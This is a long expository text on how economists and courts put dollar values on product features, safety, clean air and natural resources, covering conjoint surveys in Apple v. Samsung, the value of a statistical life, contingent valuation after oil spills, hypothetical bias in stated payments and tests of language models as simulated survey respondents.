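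Hauser was at least partly right about the irrational predictions, because any logit model with a finite price coefficient predicts some choices like these. With the laptop coefficients, the model predicts that 38% of buyers would choose a laptop over an identical one that cost $100 less. This is a good reason not to use the model for identical products, but it doesn't show that the respondents were irrational. His answer about real money is weaker, because a safeguard may be necessary even though most researchers skip it.

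Judge Lucy Koh allowed the survey as evidence in June 2012, and in August the jury awarded Apple more than $1 billion. Later proceedings reduced the award, and the companies eventually settled. Chao and Donovan call the case the most prominent use of conjoint analysis in patent litigation, but the $1 billion was not simply willingness to pay multiplied by a number of phones. Koh wrote in *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. et al* (2014) that this first survey could show only that people wanted the patented features.

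In a second case, over different patents, Apple also wanted to estimate how many customers Samsung would have lost by selling phones without the features. Hauser therefore asked respondents whether they would really buy each phone they had picked. Suppose 70% would buy a phone with every feature and 65% would buy it without one of them. Leaving out that feature would lose Samsung five out of every 70 customers, or about 7%.

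He also added an incentive by offering one respondent in 20 a phone based on their choices, plus the difference in cash if it cost less than $300. A winner whose choices indicated a $200 phone would also get $100, so choosing a more expensive phone meant giving up cash if they won.

Samsung argued that testing six attributes could not predict demand for a product as complicated as a phone. It also objected that respondents in 2013 were comparing the phones with newer ones, and that some feature descriptions covered more than the patents did. In February 2014 Koh again admitted the evidence. At this stage a judge decides only whether a method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and Koh left most of the criticisms to the jurors.

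Koh cited several studies, including the E-ZPass forecast, as evidence that such surveys could predict demand. Koh acknowledged that the E-ZPass study had not used choice-based conjoint but saw no reason to treat it differently. The study is rather indirect support, because a good forecast of how many drivers will adopt a toll tag doesn't show that a survey can isolate the value of one software feature.

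Apple asked for about $2.1 billion for five patents. In May 2014 the jury awarded $119,625,000 for three of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Apple's Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2014). Neither verdict shows how much the jurors believed the surveys.

### Pricing phone upgrades

Chao, a law professor, and Donovan, then a law student, tested the method in January 2020. They recruited people through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $3 each. After removing those who failed attention checks or skipped through the instructions, they had 363 respondents in one survey and 345 in another. Both groups chose among phones priced from $649 to $1,098, or chose none. Both surveys included battery life and location privacy as features. The first survey added two features that had ranked lower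 in value in an earlier exercise, and the second added two that had ranked higher.

| Upgrade | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours of battery life instead of 19 | $187 | $136 |
| Phone company cannot sell location data | $569 | $558 |
| Three microphones instead of one | $471 | |
| Highest water resistance instead of lowest | $242 | |
| 4K screen instead of 720p | | $604 |
| 1 TB of storage instead of 128 GB | | $221 |

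The smallest value for any upgrade was $52, for 256 GB of storage instead of 128. Upgrading every feature from the most basic version to the best was valued at about $2,242, at a time when the most expensive phones cost about $1,500. Chao and Donovan conclude that the values are far too high. They add that if a phone had 100,000 patented features worth $52 each, people would pay over $5 million for it.

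The $5 million figure isn't a fair test, because the researchers chose features that companies advertise, while most patents cover things buyers never notice. Adding up the six upgrades is also questionable. In the second Apple case, both Samsung and its expert acknowledged that WTP values for separate features do not simply add up. Two of the values are suspicious even individually. The most expensive phone cost only $449 more than the cheapest, so no respondent had to decide whether to pay an extra $569 for privacy or $604 for a better screen. The model extrapolated those amounts from choices involving smaller price differences.

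The estimates also changed with the analysis. For the first survey, Chao and Donovan calculated the value of 20 hours of battery life instead of 19 in two ways:

- Using each person's own price sensitivity gave $113, with a 95% interval from −$4 to $231.
- Using the average price sensitivity gave $96, with an interval from $96.14 to $96.19.

They regard the second interval as misleading because it hides how much people differ. They are surely right, since a survey of 363 people can't measure a value like this to within five cents. But the first interval reflects both real differences between people and the imprecision of estimating one person's price sensitivity from a few choices.

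Decisions about whether to exclude unusual respondents mattered even more. Chao and Donovan estimated the value of location privacy at $475 when they kept nearly everyone and $976 when they dropped the people who seemed to prefer higher prices. An expert could try both and report whichever figure helped the client, so Chao and Donovan recommend that experts tell the court how they will analyse the data before they run a survey.

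Changing the other features had less effect. The two battery upgrades were worth $19 and $51 less in the second survey, and both differences were statistically significant, but the value of privacy did not clearly change. Chao and Donovan call the overall result inconclusive. Suneal Bedi and David Reibstein, who had been an expert for Samsung, found a much larger effect in an earlier study. People valued extra cup holders in a car far more when the other features were trivial, such as the style of the clock.

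Chao and Donovan think a court couldn't correct the dollar values by scaling them all down by the same factor, because the errors differ between features. They compare their value for privacy with an estimate of $1.19 from a study of phone apps, which would make theirs 478 times too high. Their value for storage was about half of what Apple charged. Neither benchmark is very good. Privacy in an app may be worth much less than privacy across a whole phone, and Apple's price doesn't measure the average value of storage, for the reason Hauser gave in 2012. Still, without a better benchmark, nobody knows what the correction should be.

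Defenders of conjoint analysis can reply that these surveys were not especially well designed. Allenby and colleagues recommend surveying a representative sample and including the main competing brands, along with enough of the product's important features to keep respondents from focusing too much on the patented one. Chao and Donovan used a convenience sample and left out brands, and their respondents had no money at stake, unlike those in Hauser's second survey. Better design might well have produced lower values. But Allenby and colleagues followed most of their own advice when they valued a swivel screen, and they still could not say whether it was worth $25 or $110.

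Chao and Donovan would keep dollar values out of court but allow experts to say that one feature is worth substantially more or less than another. An advantage of such comparisons is that they do not depend on the price coefficient, so people who ignore prices cannot distort them in the same way. In the laptop study, for example, the longer battery is worth 0.6/0.3 = 2 times as much as the lower weight. Relative values still depend on the levels the researcher compares. Battery life came first in Chao and Donovan's ranking exercise but well behind privacy and screen resolution in the conjoint surveys, where the best battery lasted only three hours longer than the worst.

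## Valuing safety, nature and other things without a price

Clean city air and a lower chance of dying at work aren't sold in shops, but people sometimes give up time or money for them by driving farther, buying a more expensive house or accepting a lower wage. Economists can use what people give up to estimate how much they value these things. When people give up nothing that researchers could observe, economists have to ask them.

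### Trips to a park

In 1947 Harold Hotelling, who had earlier objected to Thurstone's survey about hats and shoes, suggested to the US National Park Service that the cost of reaching a park could serve as its price. Suppose a free park has three towns around it, each with 1,000 residents:

| Town | Cost of a trip | Visits a year | Predicted visits with a $10 entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | $10 | 300 | 200 |
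| Middle | $20 | 200 | 100 |
| Far | $30 | 100 | 0 |

The last column is calculated by assuming that a $10 fee would affect people in the near town as much as $10 of extra travel affects people in the middle one, so visits from the near town would fall to zero at a fee of $30. Its 300 visits are therefore worth between $0 and $30 more than they cost, with an average of $15 and a total of $4,500. The same calculation gives $2,000 for the middle town and $500 for the far one. In total, the park is worth $7,000 a year to its visitors beyond their travel costs.

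Most of the cost of a trip may be time, and researchers disagree about what an hour is worth. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's default for unpaid time as $20.27 an hour, the median wage after tax. Many studies of recreation use about a third of the wage, which makes parks look less valuable. Keen hikers may also have moved to the near town because of the park. The town's extra visits would then partly reflect the hikers' tastes, so the researcher would overestimate how strongly people react to cost and therefore undervalue the park.

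### House prices and clean air

The hedonic method breaks the price of a house into the contributions of its features, much as a conjoint study does with a laptop. If two houses differ only in air quality and the one with cleaner air costs $10,000 more, its buyer values the cleaner air at $10,000 or more, and the buyer of the other house usually values it at less.

Polluted places often have other features, such as more jobs, that raise house prices and can hide the effect of dirty air. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does Air Quality Matter?*, addressed this by studying the changes caused by American rules from the 1970s that forced counties above a pollution limit to clean up. They found that a 10% fall in particle pollution raised house values by 2% to 3.5%, or $6,000 to $10,500 on a $300,000 house. Simple comparisons between counties had shown little or no effect. Even a good estimate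 of this kind leaves out any harm that buyers don't know about.

### Wages and the value of a statistical life

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, we would expect one additional death a year, and together they receive an additional $10 million. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life (VSL):

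VSL = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Researchers estimate the extra pay by regression, comparing the wages of many workers while controlling for factors such as education, experience and industry. They can also look at what people pay for safer cars or bicycle helmets, or ask people directly. In a survey example from EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, so the VSL is again $10 million.

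The value of a statistical life (VSL) adds up what many people would exchange for small changes in risk, and it applies only to changes of roughly that size. A worker who takes $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $10 million for certain death, and her family would pay far more than that to rescue her from a mine. EPA once proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk", in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of death. A VSL of $10 million would become $10 per person, which is the same valuation but sounds much less like the price of a life.

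The wage method assumes that workers know the risks. If the workers above believed that the extra risk was only 1 in 20,000, they were demanding $1,000 for half the risk, so their VSL would be $20 million. The method also assumes that workers can take other jobs. In a town with one employer, the riskier job might pay only $200 extra, which implies a VSL of $2 million. That low figure would reflect the workers' weak bargaining power, and they might value their lives as much as anyone else. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so their wages may understate what everyone else would want for the same risk.

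### The values governments use

American government departments use similar figures. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, values updated in March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million.

| Agency | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million (2025) |
| US Department of Health and Human Services | $14.1 million (2026), with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million |
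| EPA's default | $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $12 million after inflation |
| UK Department for Transport | around £2 million in the early 2020s |

EPA's default came from 26 studies, 21 of them based on wages. The British figure comes largely from 1990s surveys about road accidents, with additions for lost output and medical costs. Britain's lower incomes can explain only a small part of the gap. The choice of method and studies probably matters more, so we should be cautious about assuming that any of these numbers measures what a nation's citizens want.

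Agencies also have to decide whether every death counts equally. The health department gets a value of $611,000 per year of life by dividing its VSL by 23.1, the remaining years of a typical 40-year-old after discounting later years at 3% a year. Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) describes new estimates from American wages that run from $600,000 to $800,000. At $611,000 a year, saving someone with five years to live is worth about $3 million, compared with $14.1 million under the ordinary VSL. EPA applied a discount to people over 65 in 2003, and the public outcry was strong enough that agencies have avoided doing so since.

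In 2024, by contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to show results with a doubled value for children, about $26 million. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026, arguing in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on her eighteenth birthday. Both are fair criticisms of the doubling, but parents may still value a child's safety more than their own.

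### EPA stops counting

For decades, fewer deaths from fine particles made up most of the measured benefits of American air rules. In January 2026, in its analysis of new limits for gas turbines, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it would still report the change in emissions. EPA estimated that the rule would save industry $34 million to $87 million over eight years, discounted at 3%, and gave no figure for health effects. It took the same approach in February when it repealed limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*.

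EPA argues that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". It mainly questions how many deaths pollution causes, particularly where the air already meets national standards, and its use of one national average for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had reported ranges for years and that scientific panels have repeatedly found harm below the standards. They also note that EPA gives costs in dollars even though those costs are similarly uncertain. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits, but the point about costs is hard to answer.

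Some decisions depend little on the exact VSL. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* reports EPA's 2032 estimates for the 2024 standard on fine particles: costs of about $590 million, benefits of over $22 billion and at least 2,000 deaths avoided. Dividing the costs by the deaths gives about $295,000 per death avoided, so the rule would pass at a VSL of $300,000, a small fraction of any agency's figure. Rejecting it on economic grounds would require believing that the estimate of deaths avoided was far too high.

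An EPA spokeswoman told New York Times reporter Joselow that the agency was not "ignoring or undervaluing" the health effects, and did not comment on whether it would drop the VSL outside clean-air rules. But a benefit with no dollar value adds nothing to a total in dollars. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that EPA's repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants will lose health benefits worth more than twice the savings EPA claims.

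### Asking about an oil spill

Many people care about wild places they will never visit. A family in Ohio may be glad that Alaska's coast is clean, yet never travel there or do anything else differently because of it. Economists call this passive use value, and surveys are the only way to measure it. In contingent valuation, the researcher describes a change, such as protecting a coastline, and asks people how much they would pay for it or whether they would vote for it at a given cost.

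The method came to be used in litigation after March 1989, when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state commissioned a study of what Americans had lost, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. In 1991, interviewers visited a national sample and completed 1,043 interviews. They showed people maps and photographs of the damage and described a plan to prevent another such spill over the next ten years by having two Coast Guard ships escort each tanker. They then asked respondents how they would vote if the plan cost their household a one-time tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. A follow-up question raised the amount after a yes and lowered it after a no.

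About two-thirds voted for the plan at $10 and about a third at $120. The median willingness to pay, which is the tax that would just win a majority, was roughly $31. The team multiplied this by 91 million households to get $2.8 billion. A cost-benefit analysis would normally use the mean, which is higher because a few people were willing to pay a lot. Using the mean, the 2003 paper puts the total at roughly $5 billion to $7 billion. The team called $2.8 billion conservative, partly because the figure measured what people would pay to prevent another spill, when they were arguably owed compensation for the one that had happened. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments in 1991 for about $1 billion.

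Exxon also paid for research attacking the method. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for damage claims, asked a panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge it. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could be reliable enough to serve as "the starting point of a judicial process". It set demanding conditions, including these:

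- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face.
- Ask people to vote on a specific tax, and ask what they would pay, even if compensation would be the more natural measure.
- Describe the programme accurately, and remind people of their budgets and of similar places that remain unharmed.
- Let people decline to vote, and ask them why they voted as they did.
- Choose the more conservative option when in doubt about design.
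- Show that answers respond adequately to the size of the benefit.

The largest study since then followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which a BP well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017) reported it in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*. Interviewers told more than 3,600 adults about the causes of the spill and a programme to prevent another. Respondents voted on a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. Half heard that the programme would prevent a smaller set of injuries, covering oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation. The other half heard that it would also prevent harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

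The smaller set was worth an average of $136 per household and the larger set $153. Across about 113 million households, the larger set was worth $17.2 billion. BP's settlement in 2016 included up to $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the governments based that claim on the cost of restoration, so the difference doesn't show that BP paid too little.

### Do more birds make people pay more?

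William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. They told different groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, think that people asked what they would pay to save birds from oil picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. The picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, and so is the dollar amount people give to express their feelings about it. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that respondents were buying moral satisfaction. If either explanation is right, analysts cannot multiply the answer by 91 million households and call the result the value of the birds.

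Michael Hanemann, who worked on the Alaska study, replied that the bird survey was a poor test. Its designers approached people in shopping malls and told them that the birds were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the population. Someone who cared about the population as a whole could reasonably see little difference between these figures. Richard Carson, who led the Alaska study, found in a 1997 review that most surveys comparing separate groups did detect a higher willingness to pay for more of a good. But the critics Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) judged that only about a third of the studies they reviewed clearly passed, while about half had mixed results.

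The scope test may also be too easy to pass. The Deepwater Horizon study passed, but adding dolphins, turtles and corals raised willingness to pay by only $17, or about 12%. This could accurately reflect what people want, since someone who has already paid to save the marshes may not want to spend much more. Several members of the NOAA panel wrote in 1994 that by "adequate" they had meant a plausible response, not just a statistically detectable one. Economic theory implies only that more of a good thing shouldn't be worth less, so it can't be used to judge whether 12% is plausible.

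Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, who consulted for Exxon, proposed a stricter test. Suppose one group would pay $153 for the whole programme and another would pay $136 for the smaller one. Researchers then tell a third group that they have already paid for the smaller programme, and ask what they would add for the dolphins and the rest. The answer should be about $17, because $136 is too little to change most households' budgets much. If the third group says $100, the same protection is worth $153 when people buy it at once and $236 when they buy it in two steps. Diamond and Hausman ran a test like this with wilderness areas, and the answers did not add up. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) found that the values people gave for the parts of a river clean-up programme added up to about three times the value they gave for the whole, in a survey whose original version had passed the ordinary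 test.

Defenders answer that respondents find such questions strange and may not believe that they have already paid for anything. They also cite Carson, Flores and colleagues (1996), who compared survey values with estimates from travel costs, house prices and similar evidence in 83 studies, and found that the survey values averaged 89% of the estimates based on behaviour. This agreement is reassuring for parks and fishing trips, but it tells us little about passive use, which has no behaviour to compare. People also tend to promise more than they pay. The surveys show that many Americans who will never see the Gulf would pay something to protect it. The total deserves much less weight, as does any value for a single species, because the adding-up results suggest that analysts could raise the total by dividing the damage into smaller pieces.

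### Whose dollars count

Every method in this section gives more influence to people with more money. The person in the earlier example would pay $8,000 for clean air if they had $40,000, and $80,000 if they had $400,000. If a government could clean the air in only one of two equally large neighbourhoods, and decided by adding up residents' willingness to pay, it would choose the richer one.

Agencies already depart from this rule when they value safety. EPA's guidance applies the same VSL whatever the income of the people at risk. Yet Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises in step with earnings over time, from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Future Americans count for more because they will be richer, while today's rich and poor count the same. It is hard to find a principle that supports both practices, though treating today's rich and poor equally is much easier to defend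 in public.

Using a single value for everyone doesn't always help the poor. At $14.2 million per statistical life, lowering a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. Suppose a rule lowers everyone's risk by that amount and adds $100 to each person's electricity bill. A poor customer who would have paid only $50 for the extra safety is $50 worse off by her own valuation, but the official analysis records a gain of $42. If the company's shareholders bear the cost instead, she gets the extra safety for free.

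Income weighting deals with the problem more directly, by multiplying each person's gains and losses by a weight:

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The number η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts equally. If η is 1, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, so the two people in the clean-air example count equally. The British Treasury's guidance suggests 1.3, which makes the poorer person's $8,000 count about twice as much as the richer person's $80,000. American guidance from 2023 suggested 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

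The case for weighting is that $100 matters more to someone struggling to pay rent than to a millionaire. An unweighted analysis shows only that the winners could compensate the losers, and EPA acknowledges that such an analysis ignores who gains and who loses. Opponents prefer to choose the projects with the largest net benefit in dollars and help the poor through taxes and benefits, which can cost less. That is a good argument if the transfers happen, but they often don't. Analysts can estimate η from how people save or insure themselves, but those choices show only how the value of a dollar to one person changes as she becomes richer or poorer. Using the estimate to compare different people requires a moral judgment that can't be inferred from their choices.

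## How well surveys and simulated respondents predict real choices

A survey respondent who says she would pay $30 to protect a forest doesn't have to pay it. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Researchers usually measure it by running a study with and without real payments, then dividing the average hypothetical amount by the average real one. A ratio of 1.5 means people overstated what they would pay by 50%.

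Some researchers now replace human respondents with a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and tell it to answer a survey as a particular person would. Most tests of these simulated respondents compare their answers with people's survey answers. If people overstate in a survey what they would pay, a model that matches their answers perfectly will overstate it too.

### How much people overstate

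*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies between what people said they would pay and what they paid when the money was real. The median ratio of stated to real payment was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60 because a few ratios were very high, including one of 25. For example, the five ratios 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 8 have the same median and almost the same mean.

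Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019), in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, found that the ratio of stated to actual payment averaged 3.2 across 84 comparisons. The highest ratio was for protecting rainforest, where men said they would give $72.22 on average and gave $6.14. The ratio fell to 1.79 when the researchers pooled the 54 comparisons that reported enough detail, gave more weight to precise ones, and averaged logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme ratios. For example, if people promise twice what they pay in one study and half in another, the ratios average 1.25, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a ratio of 1.

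Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, report that people overstated their willingness to pay by an average of only 21% across 115 comparisons, all for private goods and services. That figure may be too low. Their formula uses natural logarithms, but the values they print for two excluded outliers, 0.9079 and 0.9582, are base-10 logarithms of ratios of about 8 and 9. If they calculated the other values in the same way, their average of 0.1889 means an overstatement of about 54%.

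| Review | Comparisons | Ratio of hypothetical to real payment |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Public and private goods, with the same method for both payments | Median 1.35, mean 2.60 |
| Kanya and colleagues | Public and private goods, direct questions only | Mean 3.2, pooled 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | Private goods and services | Pooled 1.21, or perhaps 1.54 |

A later review, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, covers 462 observations from 87 studies and puts the ratio at about two.

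Apart from the averaging, the main difference is what people were valuing. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the mean ratio was 5.99 for environmental goods and 1.75 for health goods. It was also higher for public goods, such as conservation, than for private ones. About a quarter of their 159 comparisons also used different question formats for the hypothetical and real payments, such as an open question in the survey followed by an auction. The ratios in these studies reflect the change of format as well as the switch to real money. Murphy and colleagues left such studies out.

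They also found that the ratio rises with the amount people state, from a predicted ratio of about 1 at $10 to 2 at $32.50. But their simplest model predicts 1.84 at only $7.18, so the prediction depends heavily on the model. Part of the rise is also automatic, because a study in which people exaggerate more will have higher stated values even if the good is worth the same.

Surveys that ask whether people would buy something at a given price also overstate how many would. Kanya and colleagues estimate that the odds of a yes are 2.37 times as high when no money is at stake. At that ratio, if 30% of people would really buy a product, about 50% would say they would.

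### Direct questions and conjoint studies

Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people directly what they would pay was more accurate than using indirect methods, of which choice-based conjoint is the most prominent. Many marketing researchers advise against direct questions because choosing among products is more like shopping. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's base case, an everyday product valued by a sample that did not consist only of students, direct questions overstated real willingness to pay by 9% and indirect methods by 19%. For specialty goods, which people put a lot of effort into choosing, the figures were 28% and 40%. The possible error with logarithms would change the size of these estimates but not their order.

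They suggest that people may make their first choice in a conjoint study almost arbitrarily and then try to stay consistent with it. The resulting part-worths would look stable without reflecting what the product is worth to anyone. People may also pay more attention to whether a price is high compared with the others on the screen than to the amount itself. The review doesn't test either explanation, and only 30 of its 115 comparisons used indirect methods.

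The earlier review, by Murphy and colleagues, found that choice-based methods reduced the bias. This seems to conflict with the later review's result, but the two reviews define their categories differently. "Would you pay $10 for this?" counts as a choice in the earlier review and as a direct question in the later one. A simple question of this kind may do better than both an open question and a conjoint study.

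### Making people pay what they say

The most obvious remedy is to use real money, but the rules for payment matter. If a seller charges each person whatever she says a mug is worth to her, she has a reason to name a low figure. A procedure is incentive-compatible if answering truthfully is in the respondent's interest. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed one in 1964, which works like this for a mug:

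1. The respondent states the most she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, say between $0 and $20.
3. If the price is no higher than her stated amount, she must buy the mug at the price drawn.
4. If the price is higher, she keeps her money and cannot buy the mug.

Her answer determines whether she buys, but not what she pays. Suppose the mug is worth $12 to her. If she says $16 and the price is $15, she has to pay $3 more than the mug is worth to her. If she says $8 and the price is $10, she misses a purchase that would have left her $2 better off. If every price is equally likely, answering $12 gives her an average gain of $3.60, while answering either $8 or $16 gives her $3.20.

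But answering $11 or $13 reduces her average gain by only 2.5 cents, so she has little reason to work out her exact valuation. People may also misunderstand the rules. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that hypothetical bias was about 20% larger in studies where participants had practised the real-payment procedure first. Practice may lower people's bids, or those studies may have differed in other ways. Either way, the "real" amount in these comparisons can depend on how researchers measure it.

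Applying the idea to conjoint analysis takes an extra step, because respondents never state an amount. In 2005 Min Ding, Rajdeep Grewal and John Liechty proposed picking one of each respondent's choices at random and making the respondent buy that product. They tested this with dinner specials at a Chinese restaurant. The version with real purchases correctly predicted a diner's top choice in a further task 48% of the time, compared with 26% for the hypothetical version.

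Researchers who use this method must be able to supply every product in the study. In 2007, Ding proposed a version that requires only one. The researcher uses a respondent's choices to estimate what she would pay for that product, then draws a random price as in the mug example. Someone who exaggerates how much she likes the product's features risks having to buy it for more than it is worth to her. Hauser's second survey for Apple used a related incentive, giving some respondents a phone and cash based on their choices. But companies often run conjoint studies before they have even one finished product.

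### Surveys that might affect a decision

Researchers cannot sell a cleaner river to one respondent, but Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that people can still have a reason to answer truthfully if they believe the survey may influence a decision and that they may have to pay as a result. Such a survey is called consequential.

Whether respondents have reason to answer honestly then depends on the question. Suppose a city is considering a park that would cost every household $40 in tax, and a resident believes that each yes in a survey makes the park more likely. She should say yes if the park is worth more than $40 to her and no otherwise. But if the survey asks whether she would donate $40, saying yes may encourage the city to start a fundraising campaign, and she can still decide not to give. She has a similar reason to exaggerate her interest in a new product, since saying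 yes may lead a company to launch it without obliging her to buy it.

The evidence fits this argument fairly well. In Kanya and colleagues' data, the mean ratio was 4.53 when people paid by donation and 2.83 when they paid a fee. Surveys framed as referendums had a mean ratio of 1.15, but there were just eight of these comparisons, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply, and their answers were close to the result of the binding vote that followed. But the villagers had good reason to think their answers mattered, and it is harder to persuade someone in Ohio that a survey about the Gulf of Mexico will affect her taxes.

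### Warning people about the bias

A much cheaper method, called cheap talk, is to add a warning. Before the question, the interviewer explains that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asks them to answer as if the payment were real. Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor reported in 1999 that a script of this kind brought hypothetical votes on donations into line with real ones. When John List tried a warning in sports card auctions in 2001, it removed the overstatement among ordinary collectors but not among experienced dealers.

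Another approach is to ask people who say yes how certain they are, and count only those who are very sure. According to *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, both methods reduce the bias significantly, and such techniques work better for private goods. Murphy and colleagues found weaker evidence. Correction methods seemed to help in one version of their analysis, but the effect was no longer significant when they replaced one control variable with a closely related one.

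Both approaches also involve some guesswork. Respondents who get a warning are told to lower their answers but not by how much, so someone who was already accurate may answer too low. With certainty scores, the researcher has to decide how sure a respondent must be for an answer to count. Unless the answers can be compared with real payments, a lower average doesn't show that they have become more accurate.

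### Survey answers and votes on Swiss citizenship

A survey could overstate demand and still correctly show which features matter most to people. In 2015 Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto tested this using Swiss citizenship votes. Until 2003 some municipalities held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, education and country of origin, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic changed support for an applicant.

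A later survey asked Swiss citizens to judge invented applicants for citizenship, described by the same characteristics as the real applicants in the referendums. Several survey formats reproduced the pattern of the real votes well. The most accurate was a conjoint design that showed two applicants side by side. Its estimates of how each characteristic affected support were, on average, within two percentage points of the effects in the referendums.

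This is some of the best evidence that conjoint answers can reflect real decisions, particularly because respondents might have hidden their prejudices. Applicants from some countries, such as Turkey, had done worse in the real votes, and the survey results showed such differences too. But the test suited the method unusually well. The voters had relied on much the same short descriptions as the respondents, whereas a shopper can pick up a laptop, read reviews or ask a friend. Voting against an applicant also cost voters nothing, so the survey didn't need to reproduce the effect of spending their own money.

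### Language models as survey respondents

James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe ran an early test of simulated customers in *Using LLMs for Market Research* (2023). They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the first months of ChatGPT, choose between products hundreds of times. It chose products less often when their prices rose, and its choices implied realistic values for product features.

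According to the summary in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), further tests showed that models without extra training often gave inaccurate values, some with the wrong sign. A wrong sign would mean, for example, that simulated customers would pay to avoid a feature that real customers want. Training a model on human conjoint answers about the same kind of product corrected the signs and made the sizes roughly right, but the models still could not reproduce differences in preferences between demographic groups.

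In September 2026 Hung and colleagues reported a broader test, using 13 experiments from six published political conjoint studies. Two of the studies covered the treatment of female candidates, and the others covered climate migration, global climate agreements, immigration and housing. For each original respondent, the researchers gave a model that person's demographic details and the same profiles to choose between. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

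| What the models had to match | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people chose each attribute level | Every model passed in all 13 experiments |
| The mix of complete profiles people chose | Every model failed in three studies, and results varied in two others |
| Whether each attribute level raised or lowered support | The models usually reached or came close to the target of 70% agreement |
| The size of these effects | The models were often wrong by more than the researchers' limit |
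| Effects within subgroups | Weaker and less stable than the overall results |
| Each person's own choices | No model passed |

Matching how often people choose each level is an easy test. In the made-up laptop study, 56.5% of the laptops people chose had the longer, 15-hour battery. Random choices would make that share 50%. These shares differ by about 0.05 on the distance measure that Hung and colleagues used, and they counted anything clearly below 0.3 as a pass. They also required the models' choice shares to correlate with people's, but that can be easy too when attributes have different numbers of levels. In a study with both two-level and ten-level attributes, each level of a two-level attribute will appear in far more of the chosen profiles than each level of a ten-level attribute, even if the choices are random.

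Agreement on direction is more informative, but it can hide large errors in size. The researchers set a limit of five percentage points on the typical error for attribute effects (AMCEs). That is also the median effect size in a sample of highly cited conjoint experiments, so an error near the limit can be as large as the effect itself. In the study of climate agreements, the models mostly got the directions right but were far off on the sizes. They also seldom passed the test of how often their estimates fell inside the human study's 95% confidence intervals.

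Subgroup results matter because political researchers often want to know how Republicans and Democrats differ, or renters and homeowners. Hung and colleagues suggest that models tend to give the most common view too often. A model could then match average support for highly skilled immigrants while missing how individuals weigh skill against country of origin. For individual choices, the required score was 0.7 on a measure that combines different kinds of error. This is a demanding test, because people don't always repeat their own choices either. (The researchers could not run it for the housing study, which lacked the necessary data.)

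The choice of model also changed the results, often by more than the usual uncertainty in a survey estimate. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, usually had much less effect. No model was consistently the best. A researcher who tried several could therefore report whichever gave the most convenient answer, much as an expert witness could choose between ways of analysing a patent survey.

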